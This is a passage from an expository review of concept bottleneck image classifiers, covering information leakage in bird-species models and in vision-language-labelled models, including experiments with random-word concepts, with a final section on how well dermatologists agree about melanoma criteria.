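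Mahinpei and colleagues then trained one network to predict the concepts from a point's coordinates, without any information about the classes. Its predictions were correct 87.0% of the time. A second network, trained to predict the class from the first network's three concept scores, reached 95.9% accuracy. A network trained to predict the class directly from the coordinates reached 99.3%.

The predicted concepts were more useful than the true ones because a score contains more information than a yes-or-no label. Two points inside a concept's region have the same true label, but the one deeper inside gets a higher score. Three such scores together are enough to roughly locate a point. When Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the scores, they found a slightly distorted copy of the original plane with the class border largely intact, so the second network had in effect recovered the coordinates.

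Squeezing the concept scores into the range from 0 to 1 lowered class accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%, although the concepts and the task were the same. High accuracy in such a model is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts matter for the class. The class prediction in this toy model was also more accurate than the concept predictions (95.9% against 87.0%), even though it depended entirely on the concept scores, so a detection gap can arise even when no information bypasses the bottleneck.

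In a more extreme test, Mahinpei and colleagues used the concepts "is a four" and "is a five" to tell odd from even handwritten digits, after removing all fours and fives from the data. Both true labels were then "no" for every picture, so predicting from them could give only 50% accuracy, but predicting from the concept scores gave 69%.

Rounding the scores to yes or no removes only some of this information. Mahinpei and colleagues also invented 100 meaningless concepts by randomly dividing the space of possible pictures. The yes-or-no labels for these concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78.3% accuracy, and the unrounded scores did so with 92.4%. Rounding protects even less with the species lists of CUB, because the rounded answers can identify the species.

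### What the bird attributes can support

Saralajew and colleagues examined where the accuracy of bottleneck models on CUB comes from. They first compared the species lists with the crowdworkers' original labels for the same 112 attributes. The two agree on about 82% of picture-attribute pairs. Agreement rises to only 84% among the pairs where the worker was fully certain, which are about 55% of the total, so hesitant guesses explain little of the mismatch.

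In almost two thirds of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute that is missing from the species list, which happens when only a minority of the pictures show it. In the rest, the list includes an attribute that the worker did not mark, often because that part of the bird was hidden.

A detector that reported only what each picture shows would therefore match the species lists only about 82% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues infer that detectors can reach the accuracies of around 95% in the literature only by using cues to the species. This is slightly too strong, because some of the disagreements are the workers' mistakes, and a detector more careful than the workers could exceed 82%. For example, one worker marked attributes of the body and tail in a picture that shows only a head.

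But other figures in the audit make lookup more plausible. A model that always identified the correct species and looked up its attributes would, by definition, agree with the workers' labels about 82% of the time. The bottleneck models trained on species lists agree 81% of the time, so they describe individual pictures no better than lookup would.

The audit also covers concept embedding models, a variant that represents each concept by a vector as well as a score and computes the class from the vectors. Saralajew and colleagues rounded such a model's scores and searched for the species whose attribute list was most similar. On average, that list differed from the rounded scores in only 3.9 of the 112 attributes, whereas the workers' labels for a picture differ from its own species' list in about 20.

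Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the attributes identify the species when they describe the individual picture. They trained several kinds of classifier to name the species from the workers' labels alone. The best, a small neural network, was right for 37.5% of the test pictures, compared with 0.5% for guessing. A bottleneck model that learns concepts and species together reached 72.6% with species lists as its concept labels.

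Saralajew and colleagues treat the 37.5% as the middle of a plausible range, not a ceiling. The labels contain mistakes, and a yes or no omits details that a network may legitimately use, such as how curved a beak is. When the bottleneck model learned from the workers' labels instead of the species lists, it still named 58.2% of the species correctly. Its concept scores, rounded to yes or no, allowed 52.1% accuracy, so they identified species better than the workers' answers did. This could be due to leakage or to training averaging out individual workers' mistakes, and the audit doesn't separate the two.

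The output of concept embedding models depends partly on information that the concept scores don't show. With species lists, the model named 76.9% of the species correctly, while a classifier trained on its concept scores named 69.7%. With the workers' labels, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%, and a classifier trained on the hidden vectors recovered the whole difference.

### Scores computed from small patches

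In a standard image network, a score for "curved beak" can depend on most or all of the picture. To measure how much this matters, Saralajew and colleagues replaced the standard network with a BagNet, whose features each depend on one small square patch. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, and the patches were 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide. A concept's score was its best match anywhere in the picture. After training these networks on the species lists, they froze the scores and fitted a linear classifier that predicts the species from them.

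| Network | What one feature can depend on | Training target | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all of the picture | concepts | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 33-pixel patch | concepts | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | 17-pixel patch | concepts | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | 9-pixel patch | concepts | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| BagNet-33 | 33-pixel patch | concepts and species | 70.6 | 55.0 |

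Limiting features to 33-pixel patches lowers species accuracy from 72% to 43%, while concept accuracy falls by only about 5 points. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the standard network's scores comes from outside the local patch. They also note that 43% is close to the accuracy that the true attributes support.

That closeness deserves some caution, because species accuracy keeps falling as the patches shrink, passing near 37.5% before reaching 16%. Some of the lost information was surely legitimate, since a bird's shape or the pattern of a whole wing doesn't fit into a small patch. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that switching networks changes more than the patch size, and that they did not test every combination of design choices.

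The last row of the table allows a cleaner comparison, because the network and the patch size stay the same. Adding the species to the training target raised species accuracy by 12 points and lowered concept accuracy by 20 points. The extra species information in the scores therefore can't have come from better concept detection, and must have displaced information about the concepts.

Saralajew and colleagues examined two other ways species information could enter the scores. A standard concept score is the product of a feature vector for the picture and a weight vector for the concept, so a long feature vector can raise many scores at once. In a separate experiment on a standard bottleneck model, fixing the length of both vectors reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% but hardly changed concept accuracy. The vectors' lengths evidently carried much of the species information.

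With 33-pixel patches, computing all concepts from one shared representation gave a species accuracy of 21%, half that of separate representations, and concept accuracy fell to 77%. This did not support what they had also suspected, that sharing would let species information spread between concepts. The scoring rule in this experiment makes it hard for one vector to match several concepts, so the result may not apply to ordinary bottleneck models.

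### The head as a stand-in for the rest of the bird

Small patches also let each score be traced to the place in the picture that produced it. CUB marks the position of 15 body parts. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often the patch with the highest score for an attribute lay within about 34 pixels of the part that the attribute describes. They used only pictures in which the part was visible, the worker was fairly certain of the attribute and the network had detected it.

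| Part that the attribute describes | Trained on species lists | Trained on workers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With species lists, the network located head attributes well and most others badly. It did worse than chance on tail and leg attributes, where chance means a randomly chosen patch, which would be close enough nearly 10% of the time. The network based its scores for body, wing and tail attributes mostly on the head. Heads differ greatly between species, and under species lists anything that identifies the species predicts all of its attributes equally well.

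Training on the workers' labels weakened this shortcut. The ratio of the head's success rate to the body's fell from 4.4 to 1.3. The network was the same in both cases, so the labels must have caused the difference. Small patches limit how much of the picture a score can depend on, but the score may still depend on the wrong part.

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part that an attribute describes and measured how far the attribute's score fell. For the network with 33-pixel patches, trained on species lists, the average fall was 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1. Blurring a random area lowered the score by about 0.08, and blurring an unrelated body part lowered it by about 0.28. The scores therefore depend on the bird, but only partly on the part that the attribute describes. Blurring the described part lowered the scores of head attributes by 0.76, but those of all other attributes by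 only 0.14.

In the concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept scores by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as blurring an unrelated part (0.031). Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores gave almost no indication of why.

The scale may exaggerate this contrast, because scores close to 1 barely change even after a substantial loss of evidence. For example, a drop in the odds from 999:1 to about 142:1 lowers the probability by only 0.006. Saralajew and colleagues caution against comparing the two models' drops directly, because the scales, networks and image preprocessing all differ. Comparing right and unrelated parts within the same model avoids most of these problems, and the concept embedding model shows almost no difference between them.

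Earlier experiments summarized in the audit had similar results. Huang and colleagues found that most concepts in standard bottleneck models fail a similar location test, whichever of eight underlying networks the models use. When Raman and colleagues masked either the relevant region or an irrelevant one, concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points in both cases. Jeon and colleagues tested models that take their concept labels from a vision-language model. After they deleted the relevant region from the image, the scores were still 87% to 90% of their original value.

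The audit did not test what happens when a person corrects a concept score, but the location results are relevant. If the "yellow belly" score actually measures a certain kind of head, the rest of the model has been trained to use it as evidence about heads. A person who corrects the score after looking at the belly may then cause an effect they didn't intend.

### Why 97% and 2.3% can both be right

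Much of the gap between Koh and colleagues' concept accuracy and Ramaswamy and colleagues' median score comes from their use of different measures. Accuracy counts every correct "no", and most attributes are absent from most birds. Normalized average precision, here with a base rate of 1/200 to match the 200 species, falls substantially even when the rate of false alarms is low.

The next table shows three hypothetical detectors for an attribute that a fifth of the pictures have. The first two have about the same error and F1 score (which combines precision and recall) as detectors that Koh and colleagues measured.

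| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy (%) | Normalized precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the concept scores of a bottleneck model | 0.91 | 0.018 | 96.8 | 20.3 |
| Like a linear probe on a standard bird classifier | 0.78 | 0.062 | 90.6 | 5.9 |
| Weak detector | 0.50 | 0.107 | 81.4 | 2.3 |

Changing the measure alone turns 97% into about 20%. Average precision also includes stricter thresholds, so the last column shows only the rough size of the effect.

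Training also explains part of the difference. Koh and colleagues took their concept scores from networks in which they had trained every layer on bird attributes. When they instead fitted a linear probe for each attribute to a network trained only on species, the average error rose from about 3% to 9%. Ramaswamy and colleagues also used linear probes, but on a network trained on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, and never adapted to their bird data. Their species scores came from a trained bottleneck model, so the two medians come from different networks.

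The labels may also differ. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same 112 attributes, but they don't say whether the labels came from the species lists or from the workers. The workers' labels are much harder to predict. On these, the audit's bottleneck model had an accuracy of 80.2% and an AUC of only 0.64, about the same as the weak detector in the table.

The median of 2.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how well a bottleneck model detects its own concepts, though it does show that general image features contain little linearly readable information about bird attributes. The audit is a better test of a detection gap because it measures concepts and species in the same model. The bottleneck model trained on the workers' labels identified species with 58.2% accuracy from concept scores that were not far above chance. The 33-pixel network trained on the same labels had a higher concept AUC,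 0.70, but species accuracy from its scores was only 25.2%. The evidence on which model detected concepts better is mixed, however, because the bottleneck model had the higher concept accuracy, at 80.2% compared with 74.8%.

A bottleneck model computes its output only from the concept scores, so such a gap suggests that the scores contain useful information that their names don't describe.

### When leakage is useful

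Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. A concept set is complete if, once the concepts are known, the picture contains no further information about the class. Real concept sets are rarely complete. A model that must classify reptiles without the concept "scales" can either perform badly or get the missing information some other way.

He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The model's representation has to consist of a part for the named concepts and a remainder R. The first condition is that the remainder supplies what the concepts lack,

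I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

where X is the picture. The second is that each concept's own contribution to the class stays in that concept's part of the representation, so that a person can change it without disturbing the rest. To encourage both, he adds a penalty during training. The procedure replaces the model's concept values with the true ones and penalizes any remaining error in the class.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 of the attributes. One model had 500 extra unnamed units that could carry any information. It identified species with 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck model designed to leak very little. Both models detected the named concepts with an AUC of 0.94, and the model with unnamed units improved more when given correct concept values.

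For a given species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts. Two separately trained copies of the ordinary bottleneck model shared 4.5, so the leaky model seems to use the named concepts in much the same way as the ordinary one. Without the added penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

This is good evidence that corrections can still be useful despite leakage. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because the five largest weights don't measure how much the 500 unnamed units contribute together. The rise in accuracy from 48% to 73% suggests that they contribute a lot. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) proposes measuring this directly by replacing the unnamed part with a value that doesn't depend on the picture and counting how often the predicted class stays the same.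 The paper found that models trained only for accuracy rely heavily on the unnamed part.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, and that a partial explanation is still useful. That is reasonable as long as the reader knows the explanation is partial. However, his two conditions concern how much information each part of the representation carries, not where in the picture it comes from. A "yellow belly" score based on the bird's head could satisfy both conditions. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage is benign, but want to know its source before they credit the accuracy to the concepts.

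### Exchanging detectors between models

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (June 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about CUB in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained five bottleneck models separately and then combined the concept detector of one with the species classifier of another. If a detector and its classifier had given concepts such as "curved beak" a meaning specific to that pair, the swap should have ruined the predictions.

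Species accuracy fell only from 70.7% to 70.2%. The detectors' balanced accuracy was 91%, which is the average of their accuracy on pictures with the attribute and pictures without it. They scored at least 60% on every one of the 112 attributes. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable.

Their test does expose private codes where they exist. They trained models on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, giving the concept labels a hundredth of the weight of the class labels. The models still classified 99.6% of the pictures correctly, but accuracy fell to 20.5% after an exchange, and the concept scores matched the true concepts no more often than they would by chance.

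The test cannot detect a code that all five models share, and looking up attributes in species lists is such a code. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez evidently used species lists, because their classifiers named at least 98% of the species correctly from the true concepts, far above the 37.5% that the workers' labels support. If every detector recognized the species and returned that species' list of attributes, any detector would work with any classifier. The result therefore rules out codes private to one model on CUB but is compatible with the audit's findings.

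One of their examples suggests lookup. The picture shows a groove-billed ani, a black bird that the model mistook for a shiny cowbird, which is also dark. All five detectors gave scores near 1 for black plumage. For grey legs, their scores were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. For an "all-purpose" bill, they were 0.03, 0.42, 0.95, 0.03 and 0.93. The leg and bill scores rise and fall together from one detector to the next, although they describe different parts of the bird. Detectors that favoured different species would produce this pattern, and detectors that examined each part separately would be unlikely to, but one picture is not enough to establish which happened.

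## Face and bird classifiers whose concepts are labelled by vision-language models

Labelling 112 attributes in thousands of bird photographs takes a lot of human work, and most image collections have no concept labels at all. Many newer bottleneck models therefore get their labels from vision-language models, networks trained on pictures together with text. These bottleneck models often predict the class as accurately as those trained on human labels, but they usually detect the named concepts much less accurately.

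### How machines supply the labels

In most of these methods, a language model writes the concept vocabulary by describing what each class looks like. *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which introduced the LaBo bottleneck, lists "black-and-white striped fur" for the badger. It also lists "heaviest living species of bovid" for the water buffalo, which can't be confirmed from a photograph.

LaBo's concept scores come from CLIP, a network that maps matching pictures and texts to similar vectors. The score for "striped fur" is the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the phrase's. Label-free CBM, by Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), uses such similarities as training targets for a concept layer on top of another image network. In both models, a linear layer computes the class from the concept scores.

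Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, objected that such scores often don't match the picture. Their bottleneck learns from yes-or-no labels made by Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. A concept counts as present if the detector draws a sufficiently confident box for it, and concepts that never get a box are removed from the vocabulary. This filter was meant to remove concepts that can't be seen, but "a loud caw" remained in the bird vocabulary. The detector searches each picture only for the concepts assigned to that picture's class, so the class influences the labels.

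### Good class predictions from poor concepts

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models detect their concepts. They gave every model the same vocabulary, taken from the datasets' human labels, so that word choice would not cause differences between models. Besides the three models above, they trained a standard bottleneck on human labels and another on yes-or-no answers from LLaVA, a chat model that accepts pictures.

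The experiments used three datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the models predicted the gender label from 39 attributes such as bangs, a necktie or a smile. In CUB, they predicted the bird species from the usual 112 attributes. In Shapes3d, a collection of pictures of computer-drawn objects, they predicted whether a picture shows a red pill from 42 colours, sizes and shapes. The table gives the results for faces and birds. LEAK measures leakage and is explained below.

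| Dataset | Model | Source of concept labels | Class F1 | Concept AUC as reported | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Standard bottleneck | people | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | LaBo | CLIP | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| CelebA | Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CelebA | LLaVA baseline | LLaVA | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| CUB | Standard bottleneck | people | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
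| CUB | LaBo | CLIP | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| CUB | LLaVA baseline | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |

On CelebA, all three vision-language bottlenecks predict the class slightly better than the standard one, but their concept AUC is about half as high. On Shapes3d, Label-free CBM has a class F1 of 0.96 but a concept AUC of 0.31, while the standard bottleneck reaches 0.99 on both.

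The AUC values below 0.5 are puzzling, and Debole and colleagues don't comment on them. They describe the values as ordinary areas under the ROC curve, averaged over concepts. If so, 0.32 is worse than guessing, and reversing every score would raise it to 0.68.

It would be odd for detectors to be this wrong on average across dozens of attributes, yet even CLIP's raw similarities get AUCs of only 0.38 on CelebA and 0.25 on CUB. Debole and colleagues explain the CUB figure by saying that the similarities predict well only with a suitable weight and bias. But AUC depends only on how the pictures rank, which a positive weight or a bias doesn't change.

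The numbers would make more sense as average precision, where guessing scores roughly the share of pictures that have the concept. Every Shapes3d picture has 5 of the 42 concepts: a colour each for the floor, wall and object, plus one size and one shape. Guessing would therefore average about 0.12, a little below 0.17, the lowest value reported for that dataset. The paper doesn't confirm this reading, so the values are best used to compare models on the same dataset. Subtracting them from the class F1 would not give a meaningful detection gap.

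The weak concept scores probably stem from inaccurate labels. On CelebA, CLIP's labels had a mean precision of 0.58 and a mean recall of 0.65 against the human labels, and Grounding DINO's had 0.56 and 0.54. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Random mistakes can cancel out during training, but if the labeller always marks "sky" and "clouds" together, the model will learn a mixture of the two.

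VLG-CBM's bird result is the exception, with a concept AUC of 0.79. Its labels had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. Those scores are suspiciously high if the reference labels are the species lists discussed in the previous section, which often disagree with what a single picture shows. They may be so high because VLG-CBM searches each picture only for concepts assigned to its class. If Debole and colleagues used those lists to assign attributes to species, almost every attribute the detector could report would be on the list for the bird's species, whatever the picture showed.

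### Measuring leakage with LEAK

Leakage could explain how poor concepts support good predictions. To measure it, Debole and colleagues first rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. They then train two linear classifiers to predict the class from the first ℓ concepts. One uses the true labels and the other uses the model's scores. The difference between their F1 scores is

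gap(ℓ) = F1(scores of the first ℓ concepts) − F1(true labels of the first ℓ concepts)

They repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to the total number of concepts k, set negative gaps to zero, and take the average. Finally they divide by Z, which is 1 minus the average F1 of the true labels:

LEAK = [max(gap(1), 0) + … + max(gap(k), 0)] / (k·Z)

Dividing by Z, the largest possible improvement over the true labels, keeps LEAK between 0 and 1. If the true labels predict gender with an average F1 of 0.80 and the scores improve on that by 0.10 on average, LEAK is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. Starting with the weakest concepts makes leakage easier to see, because a score for "smiling" should be a poor predictor of gender.

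In a check with artificial data, LEAK was 0.02 for random scores, 0.96 for scores that mostly restated the class, and about 0.58 for scores that were only mixtures of the true concepts. LEAK therefore also rises when class information moves from one concept's score to another's, even if none comes from outside the vocabulary.

The highest LEAK in the table is 0.99, for the LLaVA baseline on CelebA, probably because each question to LLaVA about a training picture also stated the picture's class. With the gender in the question, LLaVA's answers about other attributes could easily carry that information. The exact value is doubtful, though, because a LEAK of 0.99 requires almost perfect predictions from nearly every subset of scores, and the baseline's own class F1 was only 0.95.

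The low values on CUB are weak evidence against leakage. Debole and colleagues caution that a model with poor class predictions will automatically get a low LEAK. If the true labels were species lists, the scores would also have little room to do better, and a network that worked by lookup could get a LEAK of zero.

### Random words as concepts

Replacing the concepts with meaningless ones tests more directly whether their meaning matters. Yan and colleagues (2023) found that randomly chosen concepts approach the accuracy of carefully selected ones as the vocabulary grows. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on CUB by replacing every concept in VLG-CBM with "bird" followed by a random word, as in "bird pizza", and letting Grounding DINO label the pictures as usual.

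The bottleneck nearly matched the original bird classifier's accuracy of 76.7% while using only one or two random concepts for a typical prediction. De Santis and colleagues trace this to the labelling procedure. If the detector for "bird pizza" is applied only to pictures of crows, only crows can get that label. Learning to detect "bird pizza" is then almost the same task as learning to recognize a crow.

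When they had the detector search every picture for every concept, accuracy dropped substantially for both real concepts and random words. Real concepts then did slightly better than random words when each prediction could use only a few concepts. The small advantage suggests that much of the accuracy did not depend on what the words meant, even when the labels no longer contained the class.

Random words can still have visual content, since a detector may respond to "bird pizza" whenever a picture contains a round, mottled shape. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) avoids this by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures. The labels then carry no information about the picture or the class, so a model that relies on its concepts should classify no better than chance. Label-free CBM still leaked strongly in the paper's tests. Its accuracy also fell sharply when it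 was given the true concept values, so its class layer had learned to use something other than the concepts.

### Why a large vocabulary can encode the class

A small example shows how meaningless concepts can carry a class. Suppose a network's last layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and its score for "crow" is a₁ + 2a₂. Define two random concepts:

pizza = 2a₁ + a₂

ladder = a₁ − a₂

Then pizza − ladder = a₁ + 2a₂, which is the crow score. A bottleneck with weights +1 for pizza and −1 for ladder will make the same predictions as the original network, and its explanation will be "crow, because of pizza and no ladder".

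The same thing happens with more activations, as long as there are enough concepts. Srivastava and colleagues proved this for a concept layer with random weights. Let d be the number of activations, k the number of concepts and w the weights of a linear classifier that uses the activations directly. The best linear classifier on the k concept scores can imitate the original with an expected squared error of at most

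λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The bound shrinks in a straight line as the vocabulary grows. The bird classifier used by De Santis and colleagues has 512 activations in its last layer. With 112 random concepts, the bound is still 78% of its starting value. The original VLG-CBM vocabulary for CUB had 723 concepts, enough to bring it to zero.

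Fewer concepts may be enough in practice because, as Schmalwasser and colleagues point out, activations tend to occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer has. If they lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random concepts are enough to reconstruct them exactly. Squashing the scores with a reversible function doesn't prevent this, because the class layer can in principle undo it.

Real concept layers are trained, so their weights aren't random, but the argument about reconstruction still applies. A linear class layer on top of a linear concept layer is equivalent to a single linear classifier on the activations. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) warn of a "linearity problem" that lets recent models bypass the bottleneck entirely. The irrelevant vocabularies they tested included random strings and terms from Roman law.

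High class accuracy is therefore no evidence that a bottleneck's concepts match their names. But the success of random words doesn't show that scores for real concepts are meaningless, since a score can detect a curved beak fairly well and also help to reconstruct the activations.

### Limiting the number of concepts

Reconstructing the activations usually takes many concepts at once. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for a class:

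NEC = (number of nonzero weights in the class layer) / (number of classes)

A penalty on the weights during training lowers the NEC to the chosen value. At an NEC of 5, a prediction for a class depends on about five concepts, which also makes the explanation short enough to read. Srivastava and colleagues report that VLG-CBM beat earlier methods by 4 to 51 percentage points at this NEC.

The "bird pizza" experiment weakens that result. A limit on the number of concepts prevents the class layer from combining hundreds of scores, but it doesn't help when a single score already identifies the class. VLG-CBM's advantage at an NEC of 5 may come partly from labels that depend on the class.

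The limit also applies to each class separately, so different classes can use different concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) counted how many concepts influence the scores for a single picture across all classes. Label-free CBM used an average of 211.9 out of 212 concepts on CUB. Their own model, which selects concepts separately for each picture, used only 80.8 out of 200, with about the same accuracy.

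De Santis and colleagues object that NEC is too strict when there are few classes, because three classes with five concepts each can use at most 15 concepts in total. They propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead. For each prediction, they multiply each concept score by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95% of the total. The NCC is the average of this count over pictures and classes. A class can then use many concepts as long as each prediction needs only a few. Even with this control, bottlenecks trained on random words did far better than chance.

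### Concepts taken from the network itself

De Santis and colleagues also tried to find better concepts. Their Mechanistic CBM starts from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the classifier's activations from a small number of active units. GPT-4.1 names a unit using pictures that activate it strongly and pictures that don't. It then labels about 1,000 pictures for each named concept, and a new concept layer is trained on those labels. The pictures come from many classes to avoid tying a concept to a single class.

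At an NCC of 5, this model identified 73.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 69.1% for the version of VLG-CBM that searches every picture for every concept. The mean concept AUC was 90% for Mechanistic CBM and 62% for VLG-CBM. These are ordinary AUCs, but De Santis and colleagues measured each model against labels from its own labeller. A high value therefore shows that the model learned to reproduce its labeller's labels, which may be wrong.

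GPT-4.1's labels matched CUB's human labels 69.5% of the time when it labelled 25 pictures at once, and 74.0% when it labelled one at a time. Some of the mismatches are the crowdworkers' mistakes. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may label more accurately. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* trains a vision-language model to describe the visual concepts in words and uses it as the bottleneck itself. The paper reports concept and class accuracy competitive with other bottleneck designs.

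The newer bottlenecks are better at learning their labels, but there is much less evidence that the labels describe the pictures correctly. Another result from De Santis and colleagues suggests that class accuracy can't show whether they do. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, a model with downloadable weights, as the labeller, the concept AUC on CUB fell from 90% to 74%, but species accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 71.4%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the concept AUC fell by a similar amount, from 89% to 71%, but class accuracy fell much further, from 72.2% to 56.8%. De Santis and colleagues suggest that CUB may be more prone to leakage because telling 200 species apart takes less information. The two labellers produced different vocabularies, so the comparison isn't exact, but on CUB the bottleneck could evidently lose much of its ability to detect concepts with little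 loss of species accuracy.

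## Melanoma diagnosis and the visual criteria behind it

Dermatologists also explain their classifications with named concepts. Melanoma is the skin cancer most likely to cause death, and early cases can look like harmless moles. To tell them apart, doctors examine the skin through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that reduces surface reflections. They justify a melanoma diagnosis with criteria such as an atypical pigment network (an uneven mesh of brown lines), irregular streaks at the edge of the lesion, or a blue-white veil over part of it.

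If doctors agree on the diagnosis more often than on the criteria, they may have something like a detection gap. Agreement is only a proxy for accuracy, because observers can make the same mistake. But two observers who disagree about whether a lesion has streaks can't both be right, so low agreement limits how accurate they can be on average.

### Agreement beyond chance

The share of cases on which two observers give the same answer can be misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose two observers look at 100 lesions and each reports streaks in two of them, but never in the same ones. They agree on 96 lesions, although they never agree that a lesion has streaks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

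κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each observer kept the same totals of yes and no answers but assigned them to lesions at random. In the example, pₑ is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.961, so kappa is −0.02, slightly worse than chance. If each observer had reported streaks in half of the lesions, the same 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to more than two observers.

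*Dermoscopy of skin metastases in advanced cancer* (Simionescu, Petrică and colleagues, 2024) reports that four observers agreed 94.5% of the time on the features of 715 tumours that had spread to or within the skin. Some features were very rare, with streaks in only one tumour. The paper gives no kappa, but chance agreement can be roughly estimated from the published frequencies, assuming that each observer marked features about as often as the final results record. For the nine colours, chance would give about 74% agreement and the observers reached 92%, a kappa of roughly 0.7. For six small structures such as dots and streaks, chance would give about 97% and the observers reached only 96%.

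### Experts on the criteria and on the diagnosis

Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement in one study, *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (2003). Forty experienced observers used the internet to assess 108 lesions that doctors had found suspicious enough to remove. They diagnosed the lesions by four methods. One was pattern analysis, in which the observer weighs all the features together. The other three, including the 7-point checklist, apply fixed rules to a short list of criteria.

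Kappa for the diagnosis was 0.55 with pattern analysis and between 0.47 and 0.52 with the other methods. For the seven criteria on the 7-point checklist, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.46, with an average of 0.34. Observers agreed less on most criteria than on the diagnosis, but the gap was modest. They agreed on whether a lesion's pattern was symmetrical (0.57) slightly better than on the diagnosis with any method, and on the presence of vascular structures (0.50) about as well.

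The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the figures for the diagnosis come from all 108 lesions, while those for the criteria come from the 85 that at least 30 observers had classified as melanocytic (arising from pigment cells). If the other 23 lesions were easier to diagnose, including them would have widened the gap.

Two later studies measured agreement on the criteria but not on the diagnosis. *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022) used 200 images, about half of them melanomas. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.05 for structureless brown areas to 0.55 for shiny white streaks. *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* (Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers from 130 participants on 477 lesions. It reported intraclass correlations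 (ICC), which, like kappa, are 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement, and are usually close to kappa for yes-or-no answers.

| Criterion | 40 observers, 2003 (kappa) | 130 participants, 2016 (ICC) | 5 observers, 2022 (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Streaks | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Irregular blotches | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
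| Atypical or irregular vessels | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Regression structures | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Diagnosis by the 7-point checklist | 0.47 | not asked | not measured |

Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues recommend that diagnostic methods for non-experts include only structures that most dermatologists identify easily. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly advise using easily learnable concepts to explain networks.

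### Features on which observers agree

Experts agree much more on some features than on others. In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023) started with 31 detailed features that 20 experts had marked in 248 images. Agreement on most of them was low to moderate, so the researchers merged them into broader groups. The median kappa between pairs of experts was then 0.77 for vessels and 0.62 for network structures, but only 0.30 for dots. When seven dermatologists judged the broad groups directly, the median rose to 0.79 for vessels, 0.76 for network structures and 0.48 for dots.

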